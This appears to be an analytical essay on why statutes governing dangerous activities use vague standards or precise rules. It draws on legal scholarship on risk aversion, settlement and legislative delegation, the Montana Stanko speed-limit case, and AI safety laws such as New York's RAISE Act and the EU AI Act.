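# Why Risk Statutes Set Vague or Precise Duties, and What This Means for AI Safety Law

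## What makes a statutory duty vague or precise

Statutes on dangerous activities place duties on the people and firms that engage in them. Legislators can make a duty vague, by telling drivers to go no faster than is reasonable, or precise, by setting a limit of 70 miles an hour. Both forms appear in laws on health, workplaces, pollution and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The choice matters to the parties who must comply and to the affected parties, the people the law is meant to protect from harm. On a highway, these are mostly other motorists.

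A vague duty, such as "take reasonable care", is one whose content an agency or a court settles after enactment. A precise duty, such as a numerical limit, is one whose content a reader can take from the text before anyone acts. Legal scholars tend to call vague duties "standards" and precise ones "rules". These terms can confuse people who also work with engineers, because a technical standard is a detailed document written by a standards body or an industry group, and it is often far more exact than a statute.

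### A matter of degree

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes precise duties from vague ones by when their content is decided. Legislators who want to protect a water supply can list the substances that nobody may release into it. Or they can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a leak, whether the substance was hazardous. They can also choose something in between, such as a partial list or a set of criteria. Kaplow treats the distinction as a matter of degree, which depends on how much guidance people have in advance, whatever the wording. If everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of the dangers of various substances, the phrase "hazardous substances" works almost like a list.

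*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) imagines three versions of a rule on when airline pilots must retire. The first grounds every pilot at 60. The second grounds any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. The third uses tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is the clearest, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may let unfit pilots of 58 keep flying. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to apply. "Unreasonable risk" is short and seems close to what the rulemaker wants, but two readers may disagree about whether it covers the same pilot. Clarity also depends on the readers, because if the whole profession understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", that wording would be as clear as the age limit.

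A law's precision is separate from its amount of detail. Diver's age limit and his tables are both precise, though the age limit has almost no detail and the tables have a great deal. Open-ended duties do not necessarily produce finer distinctions in practice. Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations draw much finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax or safety measures were appropriate.

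### Five elements of a duty

A statutory duty has five elements: whom it covers, what triggers it, what conduct it requires, how a party proves compliance, and what the penalty is. Drafters can make some of these vague and others precise, so calling a whole statute vague or precise is seldom accurate.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, is a good example. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, its entry in AGORA's collection of AI laws, gives the enactment date as 19 December 2025. The table uses the version the legislature first passed.

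| Element | RAISE Act, first text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million | Precise |
| What triggers it | Deploying such a model; for incident reports, learning of the incident | Mostly precise |
| What conduct it requires | "Appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Open-ended |
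| How a developer proves compliance | A public safety protocol, and test records that it keeps for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Precise about the documents, silent on when safeguards are good enough |
| What the penalty is | Up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones | Precise ceiling, with the amount depending on severity |

A company can therefore count its operations (10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and know whether the act applies. It can also know what "critical harm" means, because the drafters defined it as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars of damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. But the drafters did not specify how much testing or security is enough. Even the $100 million test is partly vague, because it relies on a cost that the developer has "reasonably assessed".

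Such laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but their thresholds differ. The European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" starting at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the New York figure. New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, while the EU requires them to report "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

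### From legislature to agency to court

Someone eventually decides what an open-ended duty requires. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) shows the whole process for an ordinary traffic offence.

In 1955, Montana's legislators told drivers to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. They listed the factors to consider: traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead. But they did not specify how much each factor should count. Diver had warned that such lists add little clarity without that information, and the Montana judges made the same complaint.

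In March 1996 a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles along a dry, almost empty road, clocked it at a steady 85 miles an hour, and wrote a ticket. About 190 officers patrolled the state's roads, and none had guidelines on the speed at which a violation began. The officer was the first to give the duty specific content, by deciding that 85 was too fast there, but he gave no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. Two juries then added to that content by each convicting Stanko. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the judges pressed the Attorney General for a lawful speed on a clear day, in a sound car, with little traffic. He could not name one, and answered that it would depend on the place, the officer's discretion, and ultimately perhaps a jury.

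The court reversed the conviction by four votes to three and struck down the speed clause. This returned the question of what speed was allowed to the legislators, who had originally left it for others to decide. They adopted numerical limits the following year, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an account by the local radio station KMPT.

An agency may leave the meaning of a vague duty to each officer, or it may publish regulations or guidance long before any court hears a case. EU legislators, for instance, told the providers of the most advanced AI models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and the European Commission now presents a code of practice with a safety and security chapter for them. Courts add more detail as they decide cases. Kaplow describes a precedent as partly converting an open-ended duty into a precise one, and notes that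 even an enforcement agency's public statements have some of this effect. A duty can therefore become more precise while its wording stays the same.

Each of these hand-overs is a delegation, the transfer of a policy decision from a legislature to an agency or court. Legislators can delegate through vague wording, as in Montana, or explicitly, as the EU did by giving the Commission the power to amend its computing threshold. That threshold is a plain number, so delegation does not always involve vagueness.

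The regulated firm may also supply some of a duty's content. New York State Senate bill S. 8828, which replaces the original text of the RAISE Act, requires a large developer to write its own safety framework and describe how it incorporates national and international technical standards. The developer faces a penalty if it departs from what it wrote. The bill also contains a safe harbour, a provision that treats a party as compliant if it takes stated steps. If the state office designates a federal reporting scheme as equivalent, a developer can meet the state's duty to report incidents by declaring its intent to follow that scheme and then following it.

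The effect of a vague duty also depends on whom enforcers choose to pursue. Under targeted enforcement, they are more likely to respond to large violations than to small ones. If police ignore drivers slightly over a reasonable speed and stop those far above it, a driver who knows this can live with some doubt about exactly where the line is.

### Ambiguity, leniency and the constitution

Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity. A word is ambiguous when it has several separate meanings. If a statute requires "biweekly" reports, a firm may not know whether to file twice a week or every two weeks, but both readings are exact, and a court can settle the matter by choosing one. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Promptly" has one central meaning, but people who agree that an hour is prompt and a year is not may still disagree about ten days. If a court rules that ten days is prompt,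 it still hasn't decided whether eleven days is.

How precise a duty is doesn't determine how strict it is. A speed limit of 150 miles an hour would be precise but restrain almost no one, while an open-ended duty to take "all possible care" could be very demanding if a strict judge applied it. Stanko's case shows that an exact limit can be worse for the regulated party. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) generally sets a daytime limit of 70 on public highways outside towns, other than interstates. Stanko would have no argument today for driving at a steady 85, but the earlier open wording gave him one, and he won with it.

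He won under the constitutional rule against vague criminal laws, which covers less than vagueness in general. In American law a criminal statute is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can follow their own preferences. The Montana Supreme Court found both faults. Chief Justice Turnage dissented on the ground that Montanans had apparently understood the provision for 43 years. But by KMPT's account a national limit of 55 miles an hour applied for about half of that period, from 1974 until the mid-1990s, which weakens his argument. Two other dissenters argued more persuasively that an open-ended duty can clearly cover some conduct, which for them included driving at 85 miles an hour on a narrow road with steep hills and frost heaves.

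The constitutional rule limits how vague a criminal law can be, but it leaves legislators a lot of room. The judges in *Stanko* said that the state could still punish reckless and careless driving. Montana's present code keeps a "reasonable and prudent" duty in addition to its numerical limits, for days when 70 mph is too fast. The RAISE Act carries civil rather than criminal penalties.

### Attitudes to risk

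Until an agency or court interprets an open-ended duty, the people it affects cannot be sure what it will require. A policy lottery is a vague statute viewed as a set of possible later interpretations, each with a probability. How much people mind this uncertainty depends on their attitude to risk.

Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth $50 on average. Risk aversion means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average, such as a sure $50 to the toss. A risk-averse person might even trade the toss for a sure $40. If $40 is the certain amount she values exactly as much as the toss, it is her certainty equivalent. Risk acceptance means preferring the gamble to a certain outcome with the same average. A risk-accepting person would turn down $50 and might want $60 to give up the toss. A risk-neutral person considers only the average, so her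 certainty equivalent is exactly $50.

If the toss is split into a hundred separate tosses for one dollar each, the average is still $50, but the total will land between $40 and $60 about 96 times in 100. This is an example of diversification, which means holding many risks that do not move together, so that gains and losses partly cancel. It fails if all the coins land the same way up. An investor with shares in many companies can spread the risk of one bad court ruling, and Kaplow suggests that large, widely owned firms may for this reason be roughly risk-neutral. Insurance can also spread some risk. People cannot diversify the risk of bodily injury as investors diversify their shares, because each person has only one body.

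Risk spreading aside, a firm may care little about a bad outcome because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. If a company with $200 million causes $1 billion of harm, other people bear most of the loss, and liability does not deter the company from causing the part it cannot pay for.

### The choice between the two forms

No doubt some duties are vague because nobody knew the right number when the legislature acted, but this doesn't explain Montana's daytime speed rule well. In a single section, the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) left daytime speed to reason but set limits of 55 miles an hour for most roads at night and 25 in towns. Legislators could also have obtained the missing knowledge, since, as the court remarked, highway engineers routinely work out how much drivers should slow down for a curve or the crest of a hill.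 New York's legislators likewise put an exact count of operations and the word "appropriate" into a single act. If both forms are available, why does a legislature end up with one of them, and why does it so often use one for some elements of a duty and the other for the rest?

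## The view that vagueness follows from who can bear risk

One possible explanation is that the two sides of a risk statute differ in how much risk they can bear. A chemical company with thousands of shareholders can accept a duty to take "reasonable care", because a bad ruling on what that means costs each shareholder very little, but it could ruin a family whose only home is beside the plant. The family would like to know exactly what the company must do, and might even accept less protection in return. On this view, statutes contain open-ended duties because large firms give up little by accepting them, even though the people at risk would prefer exact terms.

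No single work seems to set out the whole argument. Its parts come mostly from work on other questions, such as why frequent litigants tend to win and why people can't insure themselves against changes in the law.

### Why a large firm can accept open terms

Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, treats a vague statute as a policy lottery with an average outcome and a spread around that average. Two statutes can be equally strict on average even though one could turn out much stricter, or much looser, than the other. Only a risk-averse party would prefer the one with less spread. Stephenson points out that legislators care about the spread if they or the constituents who influence them are risk-averse. How much a legislator objects to vagueness may therefore depend on which constituents influence her.

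A large firm has two reasons to care mainly about the average. One is that its ownership is spread among many investors, as Kaplow suggested when he described large, widely owned firms as roughly risk-neutral. If a court ruling wipes out 5 percent of a chemical company's value, an investor who keeps 1 percent of her savings in the company loses 0.05 percent of her savings. She may also own shares in a company that makes pollution filters and gains from the ruling.

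The other reason is that a large firm faces many legal questions. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguishes "repeat players" from "one-shotters". A repeat player, such as an insurance company, expects to be in court often, has little at stake in any one case, and has the money to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter, such as the victim of a car accident, may go to court once in her life, with much of her wealth at stake. Galanter argues that repeat players can "play the odds", choosing whatever pays best over a long series of cases even if it sometimes means losing a case completely. He cites Ross's study of insurance adjusters, who could be somewhat indifferent to the uncertainty of a trial because their company defended so many claims.

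Suppose a firm faces a hundred separate questions about what reasonable care requires. On each, the court is equally likely to read the duty strictly, which costs the firm 40, or loosely, which costs it nothing. As with the hundred one-dollar coin tosses, the results mostly even out, so the firm's average cost per question will usually be between 16 and 24. The firm can budget almost as if the statute had fixed the cost at 20 per question.

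This works only if the readings don't all go the same way, which depends partly on who makes them. Stephenson's main claim is that agencies tend to decide different questions the same way at any one time but change direction over the years, while courts vary from question to question but stick to their past decisions. If a strict agency head takes office, the firm may face a hundred strict readings at once, at 40 each. A hundred rulings from different judges would probably spread the risk better. Stephenson is explaining why legislators choose an agency or a court, not why they choose vague terms over precise ones. But his distinction matters here because a firm with many questions may still be badly exposed if one official answers them all.

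Legal scholars often treat firms as risk-neutral. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) makes the same assumption but adds that legal uncertainty can still harm firms under targeted enforcement.

### Why an exposed person would pay for exact terms

A worker who breathes solvent fumes can't spread out the risk to her lungs, and she isn't affected by enough rulings for the loose and strict ones to average out. If a court reads the duty loosely during the years she works at the plant, a stricter reading ten years later won't undo the damage. The court may also be unlikely to change its reading. Stephenson cites a count by the legal scholar William Eskridge, which found that the US Supreme Court overturned about fifty of its own readings of statutes between 1961 and 1987, slightly fewer than two a year.

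Galanter expects that the more a case matters to a one-shotter, the more likely she is to choose whatever makes the worst outcome least probable, even if a riskier choice would pay more on average.

She can buy health insurance to cover some of the harm itself, but she would also need a policy that pays out if the law turns out to protect her less than she hoped. Shavell (2024) observes that insurance against legal change is generally unavailable, partly because many policyholders would suffer losses at the same time. If the government closes a fishery, every fisherman who earns a living from it loses income at once, and an insurer would have to pay them all. A ruling that reasonable care doesn't require filters would likewise affect the neighbours of every unfiltered plant at once. Shavell doesn't think this fully explains why such insurance is unavailable, because insurers should be able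 to reduce the problem.

Shavell's fishermen are regulated parties, and they too are risk-averse. *Legal Change in the Face of Risk Averse Subjects* (Franzoni 2019) similarly argues that uncertainty about the costs and benefits of precaution burdens both injurers and victims. In copyright, for example, American law permits "fair use" of copyrighted works without fixing in advance which uses are fair. *Behavioral Copyright* (2019) describes the common view that this vagueness deters risk-averse users, who are the regulated parties here, from uses that the law allows, because the risk of a lawsuit often outweighs what the use is worth to them.

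The view is more convincing if it distinguishes parties by how well they can spread risk rather than by whether they are firms or individuals. A family-owned factory with a single product, for example, may want exact terms as much as its neighbours do.

### A worked example

Suppose a resident has $100,000, and a nearby firm's activity will cost her $80,000 unless the firm protects or compensates her. Legislators can impose a precise duty to install a particular filter, which costs the firm $20,000 and leaves the resident with $60,000. Or they can impose an open-ended duty of "reasonable care", which a court is equally likely to read strictly or loosely.

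| Duty | Firm pays | Resident keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 20 | 60 |
| Open-ended, strict reading | 40 | 100 |
| Open-ended, loose reading | 0 | 20 |
| Open-ended, average of the two | 20 | 60 |

The averages are identical, so the risk-neutral firm is indifferent between the two duties. The resident isn't. Economists often describe risk aversion with a logarithmic utility function, under which equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Going from 20 to 40 is then worth as much to her as going from 50 to 100. Her certainty equivalent is the amount whose logarithm is the average of the logarithms of 100 and 20:

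ln(CE) = ½ ln(100) + ½ ln(20), so CE = √(100 × 20) ≈ 44.7

44.7 is about 2.24 times 20, and 100 is about 2.24 times 44.7, which confirms the result. The open-ended duty is therefore worth 44.7 to her and the precise duty 60, so she would give up as much as 15.3 to have the precise one.

The more risk-averse she is, the more she would give up. If her utility were the square root of her wealth, which implies milder risk aversion, the open-ended duty would be worth about 52.4 to her. With stronger risk aversion, it could easily be worth less than 40.

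The size of the possible loss matters even more. Suppose the firm's activity threatens only 8 of her 100, so that a strict reading leaves her with 100 and a loose one with 92. With logarithmic utility, the open-ended duty is worth about 95.92 to her, compared with an average of 96. Cutting the stakes tenfold reduces the value of precision from 15.3 to about 0.08. The view may therefore explain a good deal about duties that prevent cancer or the loss of a home, but very little about those that prevent small nuisances.

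### What costless bargaining would produce

The firm in the example doesn't care what form the duty takes, but the resident cares a lot, so they could both gain by making a deal about it. The firm's indifference therefore may not explain open-ended duties, though it seems to at first.

Suppose legislators write a weaker precise duty, perhaps requiring a cheaper filter, that costs the firm 16 and leaves the resident with 52. The firm saves 4 compared with its average cost under the open-ended duty. The resident has 52 for certain instead of a gamble that she values at 44.7. Both are better off, as they would be under any precise duty that costs the firm between about 12.4 and 20. If the two sides could bargain over the statute's wording at no cost, with the open-ended duty as the fallback, they would agree on a precise duty that is weaker than the open-ended one is on average.

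This is a problem for the view. If the difference in who can bear risk alone explained how duties are written, we would expect statutes to be full of precise, rather lenient duties instead of vague ones like "reasonable care".

The duty is weaker because the two sides can bargain only over its wording. If the resident could also pay the firm, they would do better with a strict duty, since each dollar the firm spends saves her two. The firm could spend 40, leaving her with 100, and she could pay it 30. She would end up with 70, and the firm's net cost would be 10. The strict duty would also be precise. But statutes seldom arrange for people to pay a polluter to stop, so the weaker duty seems the more realistic bargain.

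This explanation of vagueness needs a further assumption, and one candidate is that affected parties lack bargaining power. But ordinary inequality in bargaining power wouldn't produce a vague duty. If a firm is powerful enough to make the resident a single offer, with the open-ended duty applying if she refuses, its best offer is a precise duty that costs it slightly more than 12.4. She would accept, and the firm would save nearly 8. A powerful firm gains more from precision than a weak one does because it captures almost everything the resident would give up for certainty.

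The affected parties must therefore be missing from the negotiation or have nothing the firm wants. This does happen. Galanter suggests that his analysis might extend from courts to rule-making, and cites Lobenthal's account of how officials regulated parking near a pier. The shipping companies and longshoremen were there permanently, while each visitor came once, and the rules gradually came to favour the companies and longshoremen. Nobody could have bargained on behalf of the visitors, who were unorganised and may not have known that anyone was writing rules. People who will move next to a chemical plant in ten years are in a similar position.

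But their absence raises another problem: a firm that faces no opposition would rather have no duty at all, so someone else must be insisting on one. Legislators might do so after an accident, if voters demand action and pay little attention to the wording. (Legislators may also have their own reasons to be vague.) If they insist on a duty that costs the firm 20 on average but don't care about its form, the firm is indifferent too, and small advantages can determine which form is chosen.

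One such advantage is influence over what the duty comes to mean. Galanter argues that repeat players litigate for favourable rules as well as for money, so they settle cases that might produce a bad precedent and fight those that might produce a good one. He quotes Macaulay's study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers under a statute requiring good faith. The manufacturers could afford to spend, for example, $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, in order to get useful guidelines.

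If efforts like these raise the chance of a loose reading from 50 to 60 percent, the firm's average cost falls to 16 and the open-ended duty is worth only about 38 to the resident. The firm now prefers the open-ended duty to a precise duty costing 20, but any precise duty costing between about 9 and 16 would be better for both. Influence over courts can explain why a firm favours open terms when it has nobody to bargain with, but it can't explain why two sides who are bargaining would fail to agree on a precise duty that benefits them both.

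The other possible explanation for vagueness is the cost of writing a precise duty. Somebody has to find out which filters work and what they cost, and then get the details through a legislature. In the example, if this work costs more than 15.3 and the resident pays for it, no precise duty leaves both sides better off. If the firm pays, the limit is about 7.6. These limits apply to a single resident, but many people can share the cost of one rule. A million-dollar study costs each of 10,000 residents $100. Drafting costs therefore explain vagueness better for rare hazards than for common ones.

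If drafting costs explain vagueness, however, risk aversion matters less. A risk-neutral resident would be as indifferent as the firm, so any drafting cost would be enough to leave the duty vague. Risk aversion only raises the cost at which she would accept a vague duty.

### How uncertainty shifts settlements

Most legal claims settle. *The Regressive Effect of Legal Uncertainty* (Weiss, 2005) argues that when the law goes from certain to uncertain, settlements transfer wealth from risk-averse parties to risk-neutral ones.

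Suppose the resident has already been harmed. She has 20 left and a claim for 80, and a court is equally likely to award her all of it or nothing. Going to court would leave her with either 100 or 20, a gamble she values as much as a certain 44.7. Since she already has 20, she will accept any offer above 24.7. The firm would pay an average of 40 in court, so it will offer up to that amount. If they split the difference, she gets about 32.4. A law that clearly entitled her to 40, the same average amount, would have given her about 7.6 more. The uncertainty has therefore shifted that sum from her to the firm, before counting either side's legal fees and without a judge hearing the case.

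Weiss concludes that legal uncertainty is regressive, because poor people are more risk-averse than rich people. This fits the example, since a person with a million dollars could treat a claim for $80,000 much as the firm does. He also argues that uncertainty moves wealth from women to men, because people at least perceive women as more risk-averse. That claim seems weaker, because although the perception might lead an insurer to offer women less, a woman who is no more risk-averse than a man has no reason to accept a lower offer.

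Some evidence on settlements fits Weiss's account but doesn't establish it. Galanter cites studies of car accidents in which insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones, and he interprets the underpayment as a discount for delay and risk. Rhee, who applies financial economics to legal disputes, treats risk as a real cost of resolving a dispute, much as a company's financial risk raises its cost of capital. But an injured person who can't work may accept a low offer simply because she needs the money now. *Variability in Medical Malpractice Payments* (1990) lists risk aversion, poor information and a lack of access to lawyers among the reasons patients may settle for too little, and notes that others think the system favours patients. Much of the uncertainty in these claims is also about facts, such as who caused the injury, which a more precise statute wouldn't resolve.

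One-shotters are not always in the weaker position. Galanter notes that someone who never expects to deal with her opponent again can fight as hard as she likes without fear of reprisal, if she has the resources and can convince the other side that she will use them.

Weiss's argument matters to the wider view because, after a settlement, no precise duty could make both sides better off. Once the resident settles for 32.4, she is certain to end up with 52.4 and faces no legal risk, so every extra dollar for her would come from the firm. The firm has a reason to want vague terms, the resident has a reason to oppose them, and the outcome may depend on who has more influence over the legislature. Vagueness could then survive even if both sides helped negotiate the statute and drafting cost nothing.

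However, the argument applies to a risk statute only if an identified victim has a legal claim and money can repair the harm. If only an agency can enforce the duty, the resident has no claim to settle, and a settlement reached after an illness doesn't prevent the illness.

### What the view predicts

Other explanations can also account for why many duties are vague. For instance, if legislators leave a duty open only because they don't know the right number, its vagueness shouldn't depend on who bears the risk. If the risk-bearing view is correct, who bears the risk should affect how vague duties are in several ways that researchers can check.

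1. Affected parties should ask for precise duties, and large, widely owned firms should be indifferent between precise and open-ended duties that are equally strict on average. Affected parties should also sometimes accept a precise duty that is weaker than the open-ended one would probably turn out to be. If groups representing workers or residents regularly asked for open terms instead, this would count heavily against the view.

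2. Firms should disagree among themselves. A family business with one product should push harder for exact terms than a conglomerate whose shareholders own a little of everything.

3. The demand for precision should rise steeply with the size of the possible loss relative to a person's wealth. Residents should care far more about the wording of a duty to prevent explosions than about the wording of a duty to limit smells.

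4. For similar hazards, duties should be more precise where the affected parties have an organisation that can bargain for them, such as a trade union. Those duties should also be somewhat weaker than the average reading of an open-ended duty. Where the people at risk are scattered or don't yet know that they are at risk, open terms should be more common.

5. Affected parties should care less about precision if someone else bears their risk. A public fund that pays victims in full whatever a court decides would remove much of their reason to want exact terms, at least for losses that money can replace.

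6. Firms should lose their indifference when a single reading would apply to everything they do, or when a strict reading could bankrupt them. The choice of interpreter should matter as well. Stephenson predicts that long-lived groups with narrow interests, such as the lobbyists for a single industry, will prefer agencies, whose changes of direction spread risk over time. Groups that care about many issues have more reason to prefer courts. He finds the overall preference of large, broad-based advocacy groups harder to predict, because they care both about many issues and about the distant future.

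7. Within a single statute, affected parties should want precision most in the element that determines how much protection they get. In the first text of New York's RAISE Act, that element was the open-ended one. If the view is correct, the people at risk either had little say in that wording or would have found an exact list of safeguards too costly to write.

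## The view that legislators prefer an uncertain outcome

Even if a precise duty would leave a firm and its neighbours better off, legislators may write a vague one because it serves their own interests. *A Theory of Legislative Delegation* (Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson, 1982) develops two versions of this idea, both building on work by the political scientist Morris Fiorina. In the first, legislators pass an unpopular choice to an agency so that voters blame the agency. In the second, a majority of legislators would rather gamble on how a vague statute will turn out than accept any definite rule.

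Aranson and colleagues describe four options for members of Congress who face a possible hazard. They can leave the existing law alone, write a specific statute for courts to enforce, write a specific statute for an agency to enforce, or tell an agency to regulate and let it settle the political questions itself. Only the last option produces open-ended duties. Aranson and colleagues doubt that legislators choose it just to save time or to use experts, because members of Congress happily spend time on individual constituents' detailed problems. They add that if saving effort were the reason, Congress would delegate everything. That doesn't seem to follow, since delegation may save far more effort on some subjects than on others.

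### Passing the blame

Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asks why legislators set up agencies when they could write laws for courts to enforce. He reviews several possible answers, including that legislators believe agencies are better at regulating and that they want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly. He draws no firm conclusions.

Suppose a legislator knows exactly who will gain and who will lose from a rule. If she votes for a specific statute that courts enforce, the winners thank her and the losers blame her. If an agency enforces the rule, voters give the agency some of the credit and some of the blame. She will prefer the agency if it takes a larger share of the blame than of the credit. Agency officials can put up with a lot of blame because they don't stand for election. Fiorina suggests that members of Congress may even gain from creating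 regulatory costs, because they can win votes by helping constituents who have trouble with the agency.

The legislator's choice depends on which side is organised. If an organised industry gains and the general public loses, the industry knows to thank her while the public may blame the agency, so she does best with an agency. If the industry loses and the public gains, the industry knows to blame her and the public may give the agency the credit, so she does better with a specific statute that carries her name. Fiorina therefore expects precise statutes, enforced through the courts, where the beneficiaries are diffuse and the losers are concentrated. That pattern seemed to fit many of the social and environmental laws that were new when he wrote.

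This view also fits many risk statutes, in which a few firms create a hazard and many people are exposed to it. But the risk-bearing view predicts vague terms wherever the people at risk are scattered, so statutes that protect unorganised people from organised industries are good cases for comparing the two explanations.

Aranson and colleagues doubt Fiorina's prediction because they think it overstates the net benefits of the newer laws and leaves out the private groups that may profit from them. A law requiring filters, for instance, helps the companies that make filters, and those companies may be as well organised as the ones that must buy them. They also think the prediction confuses how specific a statute is with who enforces it, and this objection matters more here. An agency can enforce a precise limit, such as 10 parts per billion, and a court can apply a vague standard, such as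 "reasonable care", so a legislator who wants to share the blame with an agency doesn't have to write a vague statute.

The theory can explain vagueness only with the further assumption that an agency takes more of the blame when it supplies more of the duty's content. This is plausible. Under Montana's old speed law, a patrolman had to decide that 85 miles an hour was too fast for Rudy Stanko, and no legislator had to defend that number.

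Voters could still hold an incumbent responsible for what an agency does if a challenger told them that the incumbent had voted for the agency. Aranson and colleagues accept that this can happen when voters react to small losses or have a lot to gain from repeal, but they think these conditions are rare.

### A statute as a gamble

The blame-shifting account works best when legislators know who will win and lose, and when only one side is organised. According to Aranson and colleagues, most agencies begin in conflict between several groups, such as truckers and railways, or environmental groups and power companies. A legislator may not know how a rule would affect each group or which group is stronger, so she may be vague, as a candidate is when asked a divisive question.

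The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle showed that, under majority rule, a gamble defeats a certain outcome with the same average if most voters are risk-acceptant. Fiorina applied this result to regulation, and Aranson and colleagues use it to explain why legislators give agencies so little direction.

Aranson and colleagues give the example of a limit on a pollutant, somewhere between 0 and 20 parts per billion. Legislators can set the limit at 10 or let an agency choose it. Nobody knows what the agency will choose, so Aranson and colleagues treat every value as equally likely, which makes the average 10. They conclude that risk-acceptant legislators, and the groups those legislators serve, would prefer this policy lottery to a definite limit of 10.

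The example leaves open what each side wants. Suppose that residents want a limit of 0, that industry wants 20, and that x is the limit they get. If the residents are risk-acceptant, (20 − x)² can represent their satisfaction, so that each further tightening is worth more to them than the last. A definite limit of 10 gives them 100. The average over the whole range from 0 to 20 is higher:

20² ÷ 3 ≈ 133.3

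A definite limit of 20 − √133.3, or about 8.45, would also give them 133.3, so they value the lottery as much as that limit, even though the lottery's average is 10. If x² represents the industry's satisfaction, the industry values the same lottery as much as a limit of 11.55. Each side would reject a somewhat favourable compromise to keep its chance of a big win.

Risk aversion reverses the result. If each extra part per billion worries the residents more than the last, x² can represent their dissatisfaction. The lottery is then as bad for them as a definite limit of 11.55, so they would accept a limit looser than 10 to avoid it.

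| Attitudes to risk | Limit the residents value equally with the lottery | Limit the industry values equally with the lottery | What both sides prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risk-acceptant | 8.45 | 11.55 | The lottery to any limit between 8.45 and 11.55 |
| Both risk-neutral | 10 | 10 | Neither; at 10 both are indifferent |
| Both risk-averse | 11.55 | 8.45 | Any limit between 8.45 and 11.55 to the lottery |
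| Residents risk-averse, industry risk-neutral | 11.55 | 10 | Any limit between 10 and 11.55 to the lottery |

The last row is the risk-bearing view, which leads to the same kind of precise but lenient duty as in the earlier filter example. The lottery explanation depends on something like the first row. The two views therefore rest on opposite assumptions about affected parties, so they can't both be right about the same residents.

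Aranson and colleagues admit that economists usually assume people are risk-averse. They reply that political scientists have used risk acceptance to explain the choices of people with intense preferences, who are often active when legislators first take up a problem. They add that high initial compliance costs may also make firms risk-acceptant.

Some residents might also have a medical reason to gamble. If any limit above 5 would make them as ill as a limit of 20, a compromise at 10 would not help them, while the lottery gives them a one-in-four chance of safety. Fiorina similarly assumed that legislators are risk-averse near their preferred outcome and risk-seeking far from it. Stephenson notes that critics immediately called this assumption unusual and hard to justify. The assumption seems reasonable for a poison with a sharp threshold, but much less so for a hazard whose damage rises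 steadily with the dose.

A legislator may also want to gamble when the people she represents do not. Suppose her constituents live near the plants and she votes to let the agency choose the limit. If the agency chooses 3, she can claim credit for the law. If it chooses 17, she can attack the agency. She gains a lot from a good outcome and loses little from a bad one, so a wide range of outcomes suits her even if every resident is risk-averse. The theory is probably most plausible in this form, which combines blame-shifting with the lottery, because residents don't have to enjoy gambling with their health, though they must fail to notice that the legislator exposed them to the gamble.

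### The railway debates

Aranson and colleagues see an example of their lottery in the debates over the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which set up a federal commission to regulate railways. They rely on Lewis Haney's 1910 history of Congress and the railways.

One clause restricted railways from charging more for a short haul than for a longer one under "substantially similar" conditions. Members of the House couldn't work out whether these words referred to competition, the export trade or something else. Representative Dibble complained that one member would vote for the wording because it meant one thing, and another because it meant the reverse. The senators who negotiated the final text said that the courts would have to interpret it, and that each member should vote with their likely interpretation in mind. (Justice Rehnquist made a similar complaint in the benzene case of 1980,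 when he called a phrase in the workplace safety statute a "legislative mirage".)

The groups outside Congress were unsure as well. Railway executives thought the commission might turn out friendly or hostile. Progressives preferred a commission because they had done badly in the courts, but they saw the danger in it. A majority in Congress eventually voted for the uncertain arrangement and rejected the specific, judicially enforced statutes it had considered earlier.

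This history shows that legislators knowingly passed a vague law, but it is weaker evidence that they liked risk. The members Dibble described disagreed about what the words meant, but each thought he knew. Such disagreement can produce a vague statute even if everyone is risk-averse. In the pollution example, suppose residents expect the agency to choose a limit between 0 and 12, while the industry expects one between 8 and 20. By the same risk-averse calculation as before, the vague law is worth the same to residents as a definite limit of about 6.9, and to the industry as one of about 13.1. Both prefer it to a definite 10, although at least one side must be too optimistic.

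The executives fit the lottery explanation better, because they seem to have recognised that the commission could help or hurt them. But the history doesn't show whether they wanted the gamble or merely preferred it to the specific statutes that Congress might otherwise have passed.

Legislators can also reduce the uncertainty by narrowing the range of limits an agency may choose. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, reply to Aranson and colleagues that Congress rarely, if ever, delegates without constraints. If the statute required the agency to choose a limit between 8 and 12, the average would still be 10, but the lottery would be as bad for risk-averse residents as a definite limit of about 10.07. Narrowing the range to a fifth of its width removes more than 95 percent of the harm from uncertainty. A statute can therefore give an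 agency real discretion while exposing people to little uncertainty.

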